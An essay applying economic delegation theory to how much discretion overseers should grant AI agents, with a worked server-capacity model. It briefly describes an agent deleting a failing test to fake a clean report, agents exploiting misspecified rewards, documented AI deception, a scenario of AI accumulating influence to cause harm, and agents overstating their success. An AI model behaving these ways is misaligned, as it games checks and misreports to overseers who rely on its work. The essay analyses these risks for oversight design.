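# How much discretion to give an AI agent whose competence is uncertain

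## The overseer's decision and where the theory comes from

Delegation theory, a branch of economics and political science, studies when to let a better-informed agent decide and how much discretion to give it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) lists typical cases: a firm appoints a manager to choose its investments, the US Congress hands power to federal agencies, and a regulator lets a monopolist set prices. Anyone who uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, now faces the same choice.

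A software company could let a coding agent read the code and suggest changes, and nothing else. It might also let the agent edit files in a separate copy, run the tests, merge its own changes once the tests pass, or even deploy them to users before anyone has looked. Each added permission saves somebody time but makes mistakes more serious. A bad suggestion wastes a minute of reading, while a bad deployment can take down the service. Permissions can also differ across parts of the code, so the company could allow deployment for the help pages and forbid any edit to the payment code. Some early agents already had settings of this kind. AutoGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, needed its user's consent for certain actions, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reports that AutoGPT's developers meant to relax this requirement gradually until it covered only selected actions.

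The *overseer*, called the principal in economics papers, is the person or body that decides what the agent may do. The *agent* is whoever receives the task, which is a person in the older literature and an AI system in the newer. *Discretion* is the set of actions the agent may choose among without asking. Korinek and Balwit (2022) stress in *Aligned with Whom?* that delegation fails without enough discretion, a point they trace back to Max Weber. The agent needs freedom of action to use its better knowledge or spare time, so an overseer who approves every keystroke is safe but saves no work. The same freedom lets the agent do damage if its goals are wrong.

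The difficulty comes from *information asymmetry*, meaning that the agent has relevant information about the task or itself that the overseer lacks. Kolt separates what the overseer cannot tell before handing over the work from what they cannot tell afterwards. Before hiring, an employer knows less about a job candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and the buyer of a general-purpose AI assistant may similarly be unable to tell whether it can handle a specialised business task. Once the work is done, the buyer may still be unable to tell whether it was any good. This problem gets worse as agents take on work their overseers could not do themselves. Methods meant to let overseers judge such work are called *scalable oversight*.

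### Competence and alignment

*Competence* is how accurately the agent can tell which action would serve a given goal. *Alignment* is whether the agent pursues the overseer's goal. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment and distinguish it from social alignment, which concerns everyone the system affects. Their example of a directly aligned but socially misaligned system is a recommendation model that keeps users engaged, as its operator wanted, but polarises the public in the process.

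Suppose the software company asks its agent to fix a bug that makes one test fail. An agent that lacks competence tries to fix the bug, but misunderstands how the program stores dates and breaks the billing system. It had the right goal but chose the wrong action. An agent that lacks alignment could have fixed the bug, but it deletes the test because its goal is a test report with no failures, and deleting the test achieves that.

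More skill would have saved the billing system but not the test, and it can make the second kind of failure worse. Kolt cites a finding by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, scoring higher on the measured goal and lower on the true one.

The economic models mostly treat misalignment as *bias*, the known gap between the action the agent prefers and the one the overseer would prefer with the same information. A department head who would always spend somewhat more than the board is biased in this sense.

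In practice, competence and alignment are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Korinek and Balwit break the problem into steps. The overseer has to work out what she wants and convey it, and the agent has to turn it into actions. They concede that nobody can cleanly separate these steps. In one of their cases, a developer wants hiring software free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the software uses names, addresses and schools as stand-ins for race. They class this as an alignment failure. An employer who sees only the skewed shortlist could not tell whether the software had the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly.

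Kolt argues that problems with human agents usually come from motivation, while problems with AI agents often come from a lack of competence, as when a customer service agent misstates the company's policy in an unfamiliar case. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) agrees that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expects this to change once agents act for many users and for other agents. Kolt also notes limited but growing evidence of AI agents pursuing something like self-interest, and documented cases of deception. An overseer can reasonably start with concerns about competence, but it would be a mistake to assume that the agent is aligned.

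### From Holmström to Congress to AI

Much of the economics of principals and agents is about which bonuses, profit shares or penalties will get people to do what their employer wants. Bengt Holmström, in his 1977 Stanford dissertation and a 1984 paper, asked what an overseer can do when payments cannot influence the agent. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) states the classic question as how much discretion to give a decision-maker who is better informed but potentially biased. In Holmström's model, the overseer's only control is to commit in advance to a set of permitted actions. The agent, who alone observes the facts of the case, then picks the permitted action it likes best.

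Holmström identified conditions under which the best set of permitted actions is a single range, such as any spending up to a limit, and showed that discretion grows as the agent's preferences come closer to the overseer's, according to Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set more generally and confirmed that a single range is optimal when preferences are close enough.

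Holmström's overseer judges a set of permitted actions by its average result. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a parallel tradition of work on organisations, in which the overseer also controls agents by choosing which actions to permit, but judges a set by the result it guarantees. This difference matters for any agent that could do something ruinous, because a set with a good average result may still contain a disastrous action.

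Political scientists applied the theory to legislatures. Legislators know less than agencies do about air pollution or weapons, and cannot pay an agency a bonus for each good decision, but they can choose how tightly to write the law. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives examples of both extremes. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent and left the executive nothing to decide. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industry to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. Across 257 important postwar laws, Epstein and O'Halloran measured the share of provisions that gave policy-making authority to the executive. It was lowest in bills from committees such as Ways and Means and Budget, and highest in those from Armed Services.

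Their account of military base closings shows how carefully a grant of discretion can be designed. Congress did not trust itself or the Defense Department to draw up a list of bases to close, because members would protect their own districts and the department might target districts held by the opposing party. In 1988 it gave the job to an independent commission. The commission could recommend any bases it liked so long as each closure would pay for itself within six years, and the defense secretary and then Congress could only accept or reject the whole list. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and neither the secretary nor Congress rejected the list.

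Legislators fear that a looser grant of authority will lead to *bureaucratic drift*, in which an agency adopts a policy that the coalition behind the law would not have chosen. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) explain in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* that overturning an agency's rule requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree. The agency can therefore move policy toward its own preference as long as at least one of them prefers the new position to the old and will block a reversal. They also note that Congress seldom punishes agencies, and that scholars long took this as a sign that it had lost control. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that punishment would be just as rare if control were perfect, because agencies that fear punishment never step out of line. Similarly, if an overseer rarely has to correct an AI agent, this could mean either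 that oversight is working or that it is failing.

Computer scientists came to the subject later. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studied an agent that looks through many options and proposes one. In Hajiaghayi and Shin's summary of the result, an overseer who accepts any proposal above a well-chosen threshold can expect at least half of what she would get by seeing every option herself. This requires that she can check what the proposal is worth to her. Later work found no comparable guarantee when she has to rule actions in or out beforehand, without seeing their value.

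The theory has mostly been applied to AI agents only recently. Kolt identifies a 2019 paper on incomplete contracts by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield as one of the most important early links between the theory and AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies Holmström's kind of question directly to AI and finds that superior competence can justify delegating to a system with imperfect values.

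### How an AI agent differs from a human one

Employers use pay to motivate workers, but AI agents aren't paid in that sense. Kolt quotes the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that robots will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise and need not care about money. Fines and disgrace have no obvious effect on them either. A developer could try to build an agent that values its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that pay and penalties exist to manage. Holmström's part of agency theory therefore suits AI agents better than most of the field does, because it never relied on payment.

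An AI agent's aims also have a different origin. Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives to steer the agent. Korinek and Balwit say AI raises the more fundamental question of how to give the agent the right goals in the first place. They don't think the contrast is absolute, since parents and military leaders also try to shape what people want. Still, a developer chooses the training, not the resulting aims, and has no reliable way to determine those aims afterwards. The overseer therefore has to estimate an AI agent's bias, which the models treat as a known number. The overseer is often not the developer, and Kolt remarks that agents built by for-profit companies are not by default single-mindedly loyal to their users.

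Anyone who has a trained system can copy it at will, so they can test an agent in a way no employer could test a person, by running it on the same task a thousand times, then changing one detail and running it again. Evidence about one copy applies to all of them. But the copies also share any defect, so a thousand of them may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a thousand human clerks make different mistakes. Tests also cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and Kolt points to novel settings as where an overseer knows least about what an agent can do.

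Employers can give people more discretion as their record grows over years, but developers replace AI agents with new versions within months. A new version may be more competent on average and still fail at tasks the old one did reliably, so the overseer has to decide how much weight to give the old version's record.

### Whether the models apply to AI at all

The best-known argument began with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this described an extreme agency failure. Economists measure such failures by *agency rents*, roughly what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to have the job done, and Christiano's story seemed to require rents far larger than any in the literature. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson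 examined the exchange in 2020 and took Hanson to hold that the literature was strong evidence against such rents. Hanson objected to that wording, saying his claim was that the burden of argument falls on those who say AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied.

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the scenario needs no unusual rents. AI systems would earn ordinary ones, accumulate influence, and later use it to do harm outside the job. Models of shirking don't cover this kind of harm, just as they don't cover an employee who saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer. On this reading, Hanson and Christiano did not really disagree, and agency theory explains little about the later harm, which is the most important part of the scenario.

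Carlier and Davidson's more damaging objection concerns accidents in which an AI system does something its overseer never imagined. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the overseer knows every action open to the agent, so they rule out such accidents from the start and cannot be used to show that these accidents are unlikely. Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively and spoke with contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the overseer's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.

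A critic of Carlier and Davidson's essay answered that economists built the theory for real employers, who are also unaware of many things. If unawareness made the models fail, economists would have an obvious opening to build better ones. Carlier and Davidson had raised a similar idea with economists, who thought the results of such models would just reflect what one assumes the overseer has missed. The critic didn't see this as a problem, because the results of supply and demand models follow just as directly from their assumptions and are still useful. That seems right as a defence of modelling, but it doesn't help an overseer find out what she has missed.

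Carlier and Davidson were also sceptical of Holmström's branch in particular. They wrote that restricting an AI agent's actions amounts to putting it in a box, and that the theory assumes the box holds. They are right, so the theory can help an overseer decide where to draw the boundary but not judge whether the agent can cross it. Unforeseen actions are somewhat less of a problem here than in models of pay, because an overseer who lists what is permitted has excluded everything she did not think of. This protection is weaker when an item on the list is broad. A person can roughly survey the actions covered by "Edit the help pages", but nobody has surveyed what "Run any command on this machine" permits, even though it is also a single line in a settings menu.

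## How much discretion an agent of known competence should get

Suppose a company's website needs anywhere from 0 to 100 servers on a given day, and an AI agent decides each morning how many to rent. The agent can read the traffic data, but its overseer can't. The agent rents more servers than the company would like, because its developer trained it to avoid outages. The overseer has to decide how many servers the agent may rent without asking. This example has the same form as the model that most of the literature on delegation starts from.

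In that model the right action, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0.6 stands for 60 servers. The overseer's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and x, so an error of 20 servers is four times as bad as an error of 10. The agent observes x exactly but prefers x + b, where b is its bias. If b = 0.1, it always wants ten servers too many. As in Holmström's model, the overseer can only announce the permitted actions in advance, and the agent picks the one closest to x + b.

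### Where the cap comes from

The agent errs only upward, so the natural restriction is a cap c, the highest action it may take. If x + b is below c, the agent takes x + b and overshoots by b; otherwise it takes c.

Moving the cap matters only on days when it binds, which are those with x between c − b and 1. The agent takes the same action, c, on all of these days. Under squared loss, the best single action for a group of cases is the average of the right actions, which here is halfway between c − b and 1. Setting c equal to (c − b + 1)/2 gives c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, the overseer should let the agent rent up to 90 servers.

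The expected loss has two parts. When x is below 1 − 2b, the agent overshoots by b, which contributes b² × (1 − 2b). Over the remaining stretch, of width 2b, the agent's action stays at the midpoint of the right actions. The errors there are spread evenly from −b to b, so their squares average b²/3 and contribute 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the same figure. An overseer who delegates nothing would fix the action at 1/2 and have an expected loss of 1/12, about 0.083.

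At b = 0.1 the loss is about 0.0087 with the cap and 0.01 without it. The square roots of these losses give typical errors of 9.3 and 10 servers, compared with 29 for an overseer who always rents 50. Nearly all of the benefit comes from letting the agent decide. At b = 0.3 the cap matters much more. With a free agent the loss is 0.09, which is worse than if the overseer fixed the action herself, while a cap of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054. An overseer who considered only full freedom or none would therefore reject an agent that is well worth using. Once b reaches 1/2, the best cap is 1/2, and the agent has no discretion left because it would always choose more than that if it could.

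The best rule of any kind is to let the agent choose freely up to 1 − b, or to fix the action at 1/2 if b is larger than 1/2. The overseer can't do better by asking the agent to report x and then drawing the action from a lottery that depends on the report. Lotteries can help in principle, because the agent dislikes unpredictable results and she could attach more randomness to the reports it is tempted to make falsely. But Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that in this model the randomness always hurts her more than it helps.

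### How much depends on the assumptions

Squared loss makes the overseer averse to risk in one particular way, but this assumption may matter less than it seems to. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few of the standard results depend on risk aversion. Still, the largest possible loss in this model is modest, so it fits an agent that might rent the wrong number of servers but not one that might delete the customer database.

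The cap also relies on the overseer knowing how often each value of x comes up, which she may not if the agent is working in a new market or on a new kind of task. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an overseer who knows only that x lies between 0 and 1 and wants to limit her worst-case loss. They found that no fixed rule does better than leaving the agent free when b is at most 1/2, and fixing the action at 1/2 when b is larger. Leaving the agent free gives a worst-case loss of b². When b is at most 1/2, she gives up nothing in the worst case by keeping the cap of 1 − b, because it never leaves the action more than b away from the right one.

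She can do better by randomising what she permits. In one of their examples b is 1/2, so the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. If she instead fixes the action at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1, the worst case falls to 3/16. Fixing the action protects her when x is low, and letting the agent choose protects her when x is high. The best rule of this kind always permits one low default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and permits a higher range whose ends she draws at random. Few companies would probably set permissions at random, but a default with a gap above it appears again below for a different reason.

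Anesi and Seidmann changed a different assumption, that x can take any value in a range. In many real decisions, x has only a few possible values. Suppose an agent watches a new software release, which is either sound (x = 0) or broken (x = 1), and decides how much of it to roll back. If it can roll back any fraction, an agent with a bias of 0.3 will undo 30 percent of a sound release. If it may only roll back everything or nothing, it leaves the sound release alone, because 0 is closer than 1 to the 0.3 it would like. It does exactly what the overseer wants in both cases, despite its bias.

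Anesi and Seidmann interpret some jury instructions as the same device. Jurors who suspect murder but can't agree on it may be tempted to compromise on manslaughter, so judges instruct them to convict on the lesser charge only if they find that this offence took place. Jurors who are unsure must then acquit. As the number of possible facts grows, the gaps between permitted actions shrink and the best set approaches a simple range with a cap. When there are only a few discrete options, the overseer should consider which compromises to forbid as well as where to put the cap.

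### Adding competence

So far the agent has known x perfectly. Now suppose its signal equals x with probability q and is otherwise noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent cannot tell which it has received. The rest of this subsection applies the standard model's logic to this case as an illustration, and its numbers are not published results.

A sensible agent discounts a signal it doesn't fully trust. Its best estimate of x is q times the signal plus (1 − q) times 1/2. With q = 0.6, a signal of 1 becomes an estimate of 0.8 and a signal of 0 becomes 0.2. The estimates are spread evenly over a range of width q centred on 1/2. An agent with q = 0 always estimates 1/2, which is what the overseer would have guessed.

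The overseer's loss now has two parts. The first is the error in the agent's estimate, which averages (1 − q²)/12 whatever the agent is permitted to do. The second comes from the distance between the agent's action and its estimate, and minimizing it is the original problem on a narrower range. The highest estimate is now 1/2 + q/2, so by the same argument as before, the cap is 1/2 + q/2 − b instead of 1 − b. If b is at least q/2, this cap would be at or below 1/2, and the overseer does best to fix the action at 1/2 and give no discretion. If b is smaller than q/2, her total loss is (1 − q²)/12 + b² − 4b³/(3q).

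An overseer who fixes the action has a loss of 1/12. The table shows, for two levels of bias, the cap and how much of that loss the overseer avoids by delegating.

| Competence q | Cap, b = 0.1 | Loss avoided, b = 0.1 | Cap, b = 0.25 | Loss avoided, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no discretion | 0% | no discretion | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 8% | no discretion | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 27% | 0.55 | 3% |
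| 0.8 | 0.80 | 54% | 0.65 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.75 | 50% |

The cap rises steadily with competence, but the benefit rises much faster. With a bias of 0.1, going from q = 0.4 to q = 0.6 avoids another 19 percent of the loss, and going from 0.8 to 1 avoids another 36 percent. A mediocre agent helps little here, even with the best cap. The range of actions the agent uses has width q − 2b, so an extra 0.2 of competence offsets the effect of an extra 0.1 of bias on discretion.

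These results assume that the overseer knows q and b, which she rarely does, and that the agent knows q and discounts its signal accordingly. An agent that took every signal at face value would rent 10 servers on a signal of 0, when the best estimate is 20. For such an agent, with q = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the best range runs from about 0.24 to 0.67. The overseer needs a floor as well as a slightly lower cap, because overconfidence leads to errors in both directions. An AI agent that is poorly calibrated about its own reliability should therefore get less discretion than an equally competent agent that is well calibrated.

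### The two classic principles

The cap formula reflects the two main generalisations of the delegation literature. The first is Holmström's result that discretion should grow as preferences get closer, which political scientists call the *ally principle*. In the formula, the cap rises as b falls. The second is that an agent should get more discretion where it knows more than the overseer does. It may know more because it is more competent, or because the right action is harder for her to predict. The version about unpredictability is called the *uncertainty principle*. If x could fall anywhere from −a to 1 + a, the best range would widen to run from b − a to 1 + a − b. Laussel and Long (2019) similarly found that voters who limit what a politician may decide should leave a wider range open when the state of the world is more uncertain.

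Neither principle holds in every model. Anesi and Seidmann cite work by Alonso and Matouschek in which the overseer may give a better-aligned agent less discretion if the agent's bias varies with the circumstances. They also construct a case with three possible facts in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

The evidence from governments and firms is mixed for the ally principle and better for the uncertainty principle. Studies of the ally principle use divided government as a stand-in for bias, assuming that an agency's aims differ more from the legislature's when different parties control the executive and the legislature. Anesi and Seidmann report that John Huber and Charles Shipan's data supported the ally principle, while Craig Volden's did not, though Volden found strong support for the uncertainty principle. A study of firms by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues also seems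 to fit the uncertainty principle, since firms in riskier environments were more likely to decentralise decisions. Divided government is a crude measure of how far an agency's aims differ from a legislature's, so the inconsistent results are only weak evidence against the ally principle.

Together, the principles suggest a simple policy of widening an AI agent's permissions as it becomes more competent. The cap formula supports this policy, but several other models don't. The results differ because the models define competence differently and have the overseer enforce her limits in different ways.

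### When ignorance helps

In the illustration above, a more competent agent always serves the overseer better, provided she sets the cap correctly. The same is true in Bendor and Meirowitz's model, where an agent either knows x or knows nothing. Anesi and Seidmann studied a different kind of incompetence, in which the agent can tell most situations apart but not all. They found that at intermediate levels of bias, some agent of this kind serves the overseer better than a full expert does.

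One of their examples has four equally likely right actions of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With a bias of 0.4, the best set of actions to allow an expert is 0.2, 0.6 and about 0.87, which gives the overseer an average loss of 0.042. She would like to drop 0.6, because it is too high when the right action is 0 or 1/3, but an expert who saw that the right action was 1/3 would then choose 0.87.

An agent that cannot distinguish 0 from 1/3 has to choose one action for both cases, and it is less willing to choose 0.87 because the right action might be 0. The overseer can offer it just two actions, about 0.27 and 0.87, and it will take the lower one in both cases. The overseer's average loss falls to 0.033, about a fifth less than with the expert, because the agent cannot use the distinction between 0 and 1/3 for its own ends.

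This can't justify choosing AI agents for their blind spots, because the agent has to be ignorant of the right things and the overseer has to know what they are. But she can sometimes create the ignorance herself. Access to information is a permission like any other, and giving a biased agent more of it isn't always an improvement. A company might, for example, withhold from its server agent a piece of data that the agent mainly uses to justify renting more servers.

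### Agents that miss what they aim at

Competence can also mean skill at carrying out a decision, rather than knowing which decision is right. In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) argued that the standard principles of delegation no longer hold when government agencies lack this skill. They explained the mechanism in a companion chapter on the US Congress, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*.

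In that chapter's model, a legislature passes a law that permits a range of policies, and an agency with its own preferred policy carries it out. The agency aims for some policy but misses by a random amount. For instance, a pension office may write clear eligibility rules, while its local staff pay people who don't qualify and turn away people who do. The legislature sees the outcome but not the policy the agency aimed for. If the outcome falls outside the permitted range, the agency may be caught and penalized.

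An agency that wants to go beyond the legal limit must weigh a policy it prefers against a higher risk of the penalty. If it usually hits what it aims at, aiming closer to the limit sharply raises that risk, so it holds back. If its errors are large, it will often break the law by accident wherever it aims. Changing its aim then barely affects the risk, so it has little reason not to aim at what it wants. Huber and McCarty call this the *compliance effect*. When penalties are small relative to the errors, doubling the size of the largest error halves how far any law can move the agency from its own preference.

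A legislature therefore has to give an inept agency more discretion, because the agency would ignore a tight law. It can expect a more competent agency to follow more detailed instructions, so discretion falls as competence rises, which is the reverse of what the cap formula implies. The legislature doesn't benefit from the extra discretion and always prefers the more capable agency.

Huber and McCarty report that Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code per two-year term in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883, about 340 in the decade after it, and more than 1,300 by around 1920, when the merit system covered 80 percent of federal employees. This history is suggestive, but they don't claim that better agencies caused the growth in lawmaking. Even if better agencies did cause it, Congress may have been responding to an expectation that capable agencies would waste less,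 which requires no compliance effect.

The cap formula and the compliance effect lead to opposite conclusions because they assume different kinds of limit. The cap formula assumes that the agent cannot exceed the cap, while Huber and McCarty assume that it can and that only a possible penalty deters it. AI agents face both kinds of limit. If the company's cloud account rejects any order above 90 servers, the limit holds however clumsy the agent is. An instruction such as "avoid changes that disrupt customers" works more like a law, since the agent can break it and the overseer finds out afterwards, if at all.

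Even for such instructions, an AI agent fits the model imperfectly. Fines mean little to a deployed system, so it may never make the calculation that drives the compliance effect. A similar effect could arise during training, where developers do penalise bad outcomes. If the outcomes depend mostly on chance, the penalty falls almost equally on careful and careless behaviour, and the system learns little about the difference. Unlike Congress, the overseer can often log every command an agent issues, so she can penalise or block an attempt without waiting for the result. However, the log doesn't always show what the agent was trying to achieve.

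Finally, Huber and McCarty assume that agencies know no more than legislators about which policies work. They name this as the main assumption to change in later work, since real agencies usually have more expertise. An AI agent may be well informed but clumsy, for example if it diagnoses a fault correctly and then botches the repair. That is a reason to let it recommend repairs but not carry them out. An overseer who rates it with a single competence score would miss the difference between its knowledge and its skill.

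### Discretion as a reason to learn

The models so far take the agent's competence as given. But people usually have to work to become competent, and they may not bother if nobody will let them use what they learn. Gailmard and Patty built a theory of the civil service on this idea in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007).

The model has two types of bureaucrats. "Zealots" care about policy, and "slackers" care only about pay. Either type can become an expert at some personal sacrifice, but the expertise is worth little outside government, and government pays less than private employers. The legislature's only decision, made afresh in each of two periods, is how far a bureaucrat's choices may depart from the standard policy. It can't offer bonuses for expertise.

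In Gailmard and Patty's model, a bureaucrat who has learned nothing gets no discretion, because the legislature could decide just as well alone. An expert gets some. Slackers don't care about the chance to shape policy, so they never study and soon leave for better pay. Zealots value that chance and may study to get it. The legislature can therefore have either experts with their own agenda or no experts, because a neutral bureaucrat who would faithfully carry out its wishes has no reason to acquire expertise.

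The result holds only if acquiring expertise takes a moderate amount of effort. If it took little effort, zealots would acquire it for a single period's influence, and if it took a great deal, no amount of discretion would be enough to motivate them. Job security also matters, since zealots will put in more effort if they expect to stay and use what they have learned.

Discretion and competence still go together here, but an overseer who treats competence as fixed will misunderstand why. If she sees an uninformed bureaucrat and concludes that bureaucrats should never get discretion, she removes their reason to become informed.

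Very little of this carries over to an AI agent. The developer pays for training, and the agent doesn't decide whether to study in the hope of a better position later. It also has nothing like a secure job. The developer does decide how much to invest, but customers can reward a developer with money, which Gailmard and Patty's legislature can't do for its bureaucrats. An AI agent that worked harder because it expected more freedom in future would resemble their zealots, and its overseer should ask what it wanted the freedom for.

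Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, studied a shorter-term version of the problem that is closer to how AI agents work. Their agent starts each decision knowing no more than the overseer. The more effort it makes, the more likely it is to learn the right action, but it would rather avoid effort, and the overseer doesn't see how much it makes. It makes more effort when knowing the right action would improve its choice more, so it has no reason to make any if she permits only one action.

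Discretion alone may not be enough to make an agent learn, because an agent with a wide range of choices can also just guess. Ball and Gao found that when the bias is small, the best set of permitted actions therefore has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would choose if it knew nothing. The gap makes guessing less attractive without taking much away from an informed agent. If learning takes a lot of effort, permitting one extreme action that both sides consider too high in every case can also help. The agent uses this action only when it discovers that x is very high, and being able to use it gives the agent another reason to find out.

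They also found that, for a range of effort costs, the overseer prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. In the server example, an agent with no bias and no information would rent 50 servers, which is also the overseer's best guess. If she forbids everything between 40 and 60 to make it look at the data, she is worse off whenever it fails to learn anything, because it can't rent 50. An uninformed agent with a bias of 0.1 would rent 60. If she forbids everything from just above 50 to just above 70, that agent would rent 50 instead, which is worse for the agent and better for her. She can therefore discourage this agent from guessing without being worse off when it does guess.

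The assumption that the agent would rather avoid effort could hold for an AI agent. If its developer penalised long or slow answers in training, it may be reluctant to read another file or run another test. The assumption that effort is hidden fits less well. The overseer can often see which files the agent opened and which tests it ran, and can require it to check the traffic data before it orders anything. A direct requirement is easier to get right than a carefully placed gap, although it can't guarantee that the agent makes good use of what it reads.

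A gap can still be useful when effort plays no part. Ball and Gao describe a 2018 paper by Semenov in which the agent either knows the right action or doesn't, and can't change which. The best set again has a gap around the agent's favourite guess, because the gap pushes an uninformed agent toward a less biased choice. In the server example, forbidding the range from 50 to 70 makes the overseer better off by 0.01 whenever the agent is guessing. When the agent knows the answer, the gap makes her worse off by less than 0.001 on average, because the agent must sometimes round up or down. By this illustrative calculation, the gap helps her overall unless the agent knows the answer more than about 94 percent of the time. This requires an agent that can tell when it is guessing. One that mistakes a guess for knowledge will choose whichever side of the gap is closer to its guess.

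## What it costs to judge competence too low or too high

The cap formula needs a value for the agent's competence, q, which the overseer often has to guess. Guessing too low leaves a good agent idle, while guessing too high gives a poor agent room to do damage. The server example can show how much harm each mistake does, though its figures are illustrations built on the standard model, not published results.

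### The two mistakes compared

Suppose the agent has q = 0.8 and a bias of 0.1, but its overseer believes that q is only 0.1. Under the formula, the agent then gets no discretion, so she rents 50 servers every day and has an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If she had known the true q, she would have set the cap at 0.80. Her expected loss would then have been 0.038, with (1 − 0.64)/12 = 0.030 from the error in the agent's estimates and about 0.008 from its bias. Her underestimate therefore raises her expected loss by 0.045 and her typical error from 20 servers to 29.

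Now suppose q is 0.1 and she believes it is 0.8. She sets the cap at 0.80 when she should have kept the decision for herself. How much worse off this leaves her depends on what the agent believes about its own signal.

If the agent knows its signal is nearly worthless, its estimates stay between 0.45 and 0.55 whatever the traffic data show. It adds its bias and rents between 55 and 65 servers, so it never reaches the cap. The loss is (1 − 0.01)/12 for the poor estimates plus 0.01 for the bias, or 0.0925, which is only about 0.009 more than the loss from renting 50 servers every day.

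If the agent shares the overseer's belief that q is 0.8, it reacts strongly to noise. It rents 20 servers on a signal of 0, when the best estimate is 45, and 80 on a signal of 1, when the best estimate is 55. The average squared distance between its action and the best estimate rises from 0.01 to about 0.035. The total loss is 0.117, and the overestimate adds 0.034 to the loss.

| True q | Believed q | What the agent believes about its q | Cap | Cost of the mistake |
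|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | the truth | no discretion | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | the truth | 0.80 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | the same as the overseer | 0.80 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | the truth | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | the truth | 0.80 | 0.001 |

Overestimating an agent's competence does little harm if the agent knows its own limits, because it then hardly uses the discretion it should not have. At worst, it guesses 0.5 every day and adds its bias, b, so the loss from trusting it too much is at most b², here 0.01. Withholding discretion from a perfect agent causes a loss of 0.075. The 0.01 bound no longer holds when the agent shares the overseer's error, and if both believe that a worthless signal is perfect, the loss is also 0.075.

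The last two rows of the table show that moderate mistakes matter little. The loss changes slowly near the best cap, so an error of 0.2 in q adds almost nothing to it as long as the overseer still delegates. Most of the loss from underestimating competence comes from refusing to delegate at all.

### Whether AI agents know their limits

Current AI agents are more like the agent that shares its overseer's error than the one that knows the truth. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents that had finished a task how likely they were to have succeeded. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77 percent success rate but had succeeded on only 22 percent of tasks. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the most accurate estimates, but these were still too high.

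*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. An overseer can use this partial self-knowledge. If an agent reports 90 percent confidence when its true success rate is 60 percent, and 50 percent when the true rate is 20, she can learn to discount its reports. She can't do that when confidence and accuracy are unrelated. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found something close to this in agents that carry out physical tasks. Across eight models, changes in confidence did not track accuracy.

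The overseer may be able to reduce the harm from trusting an agent too much by giving it more information, even if this does nothing for the agent's underlying skill. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, but giving them more information reduced the error.

### Too little confidence and too much

An agent can also trust a good signal too little. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks how much an employer would want an employee to trust private information when the employer and employee disagree about the best action. If the disagreement is the same whatever the employee learns, as with the server agent's constant bias, the employer wants an employee who judges the information correctly. If the employee adjusts too little to the facts, the employer may prefer one who is overconfident in the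 information.

In one of Espitia's examples, the right action is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the employee sees a signal that is correct four times in five. The employee is reluctant to make large changes and would choose 3 if sure the right action is 0, and 6.33 if sure it is 10. An employer who decides alone chooses 5 and has a squared loss of 25. An overconfident employee who treats every signal as certain chooses 3 or 6.33, for an average loss of 17.89. A well-calibrated employee would hedge between those two actions and have a higher average loss, about 20.1, because overconfidence partly offsets the reluctance to make large changes.

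In this example, an employee who thinks the signal is worthless always chooses 4.67, for a loss of 25.1, which is slightly worse than having no employee. Someone who ignores private information makes the same choice as an uninformed employer, shifted by their own average bias, so a biased employee with no confidence is never worth delegating to. An overconfident employee reacts too strongly to the information but at least uses it. Espitia concludes that an employer should make the decision herself if the employee is extremely underconfident, but that delegating to an extremely overconfident employee can still be worthwhile.

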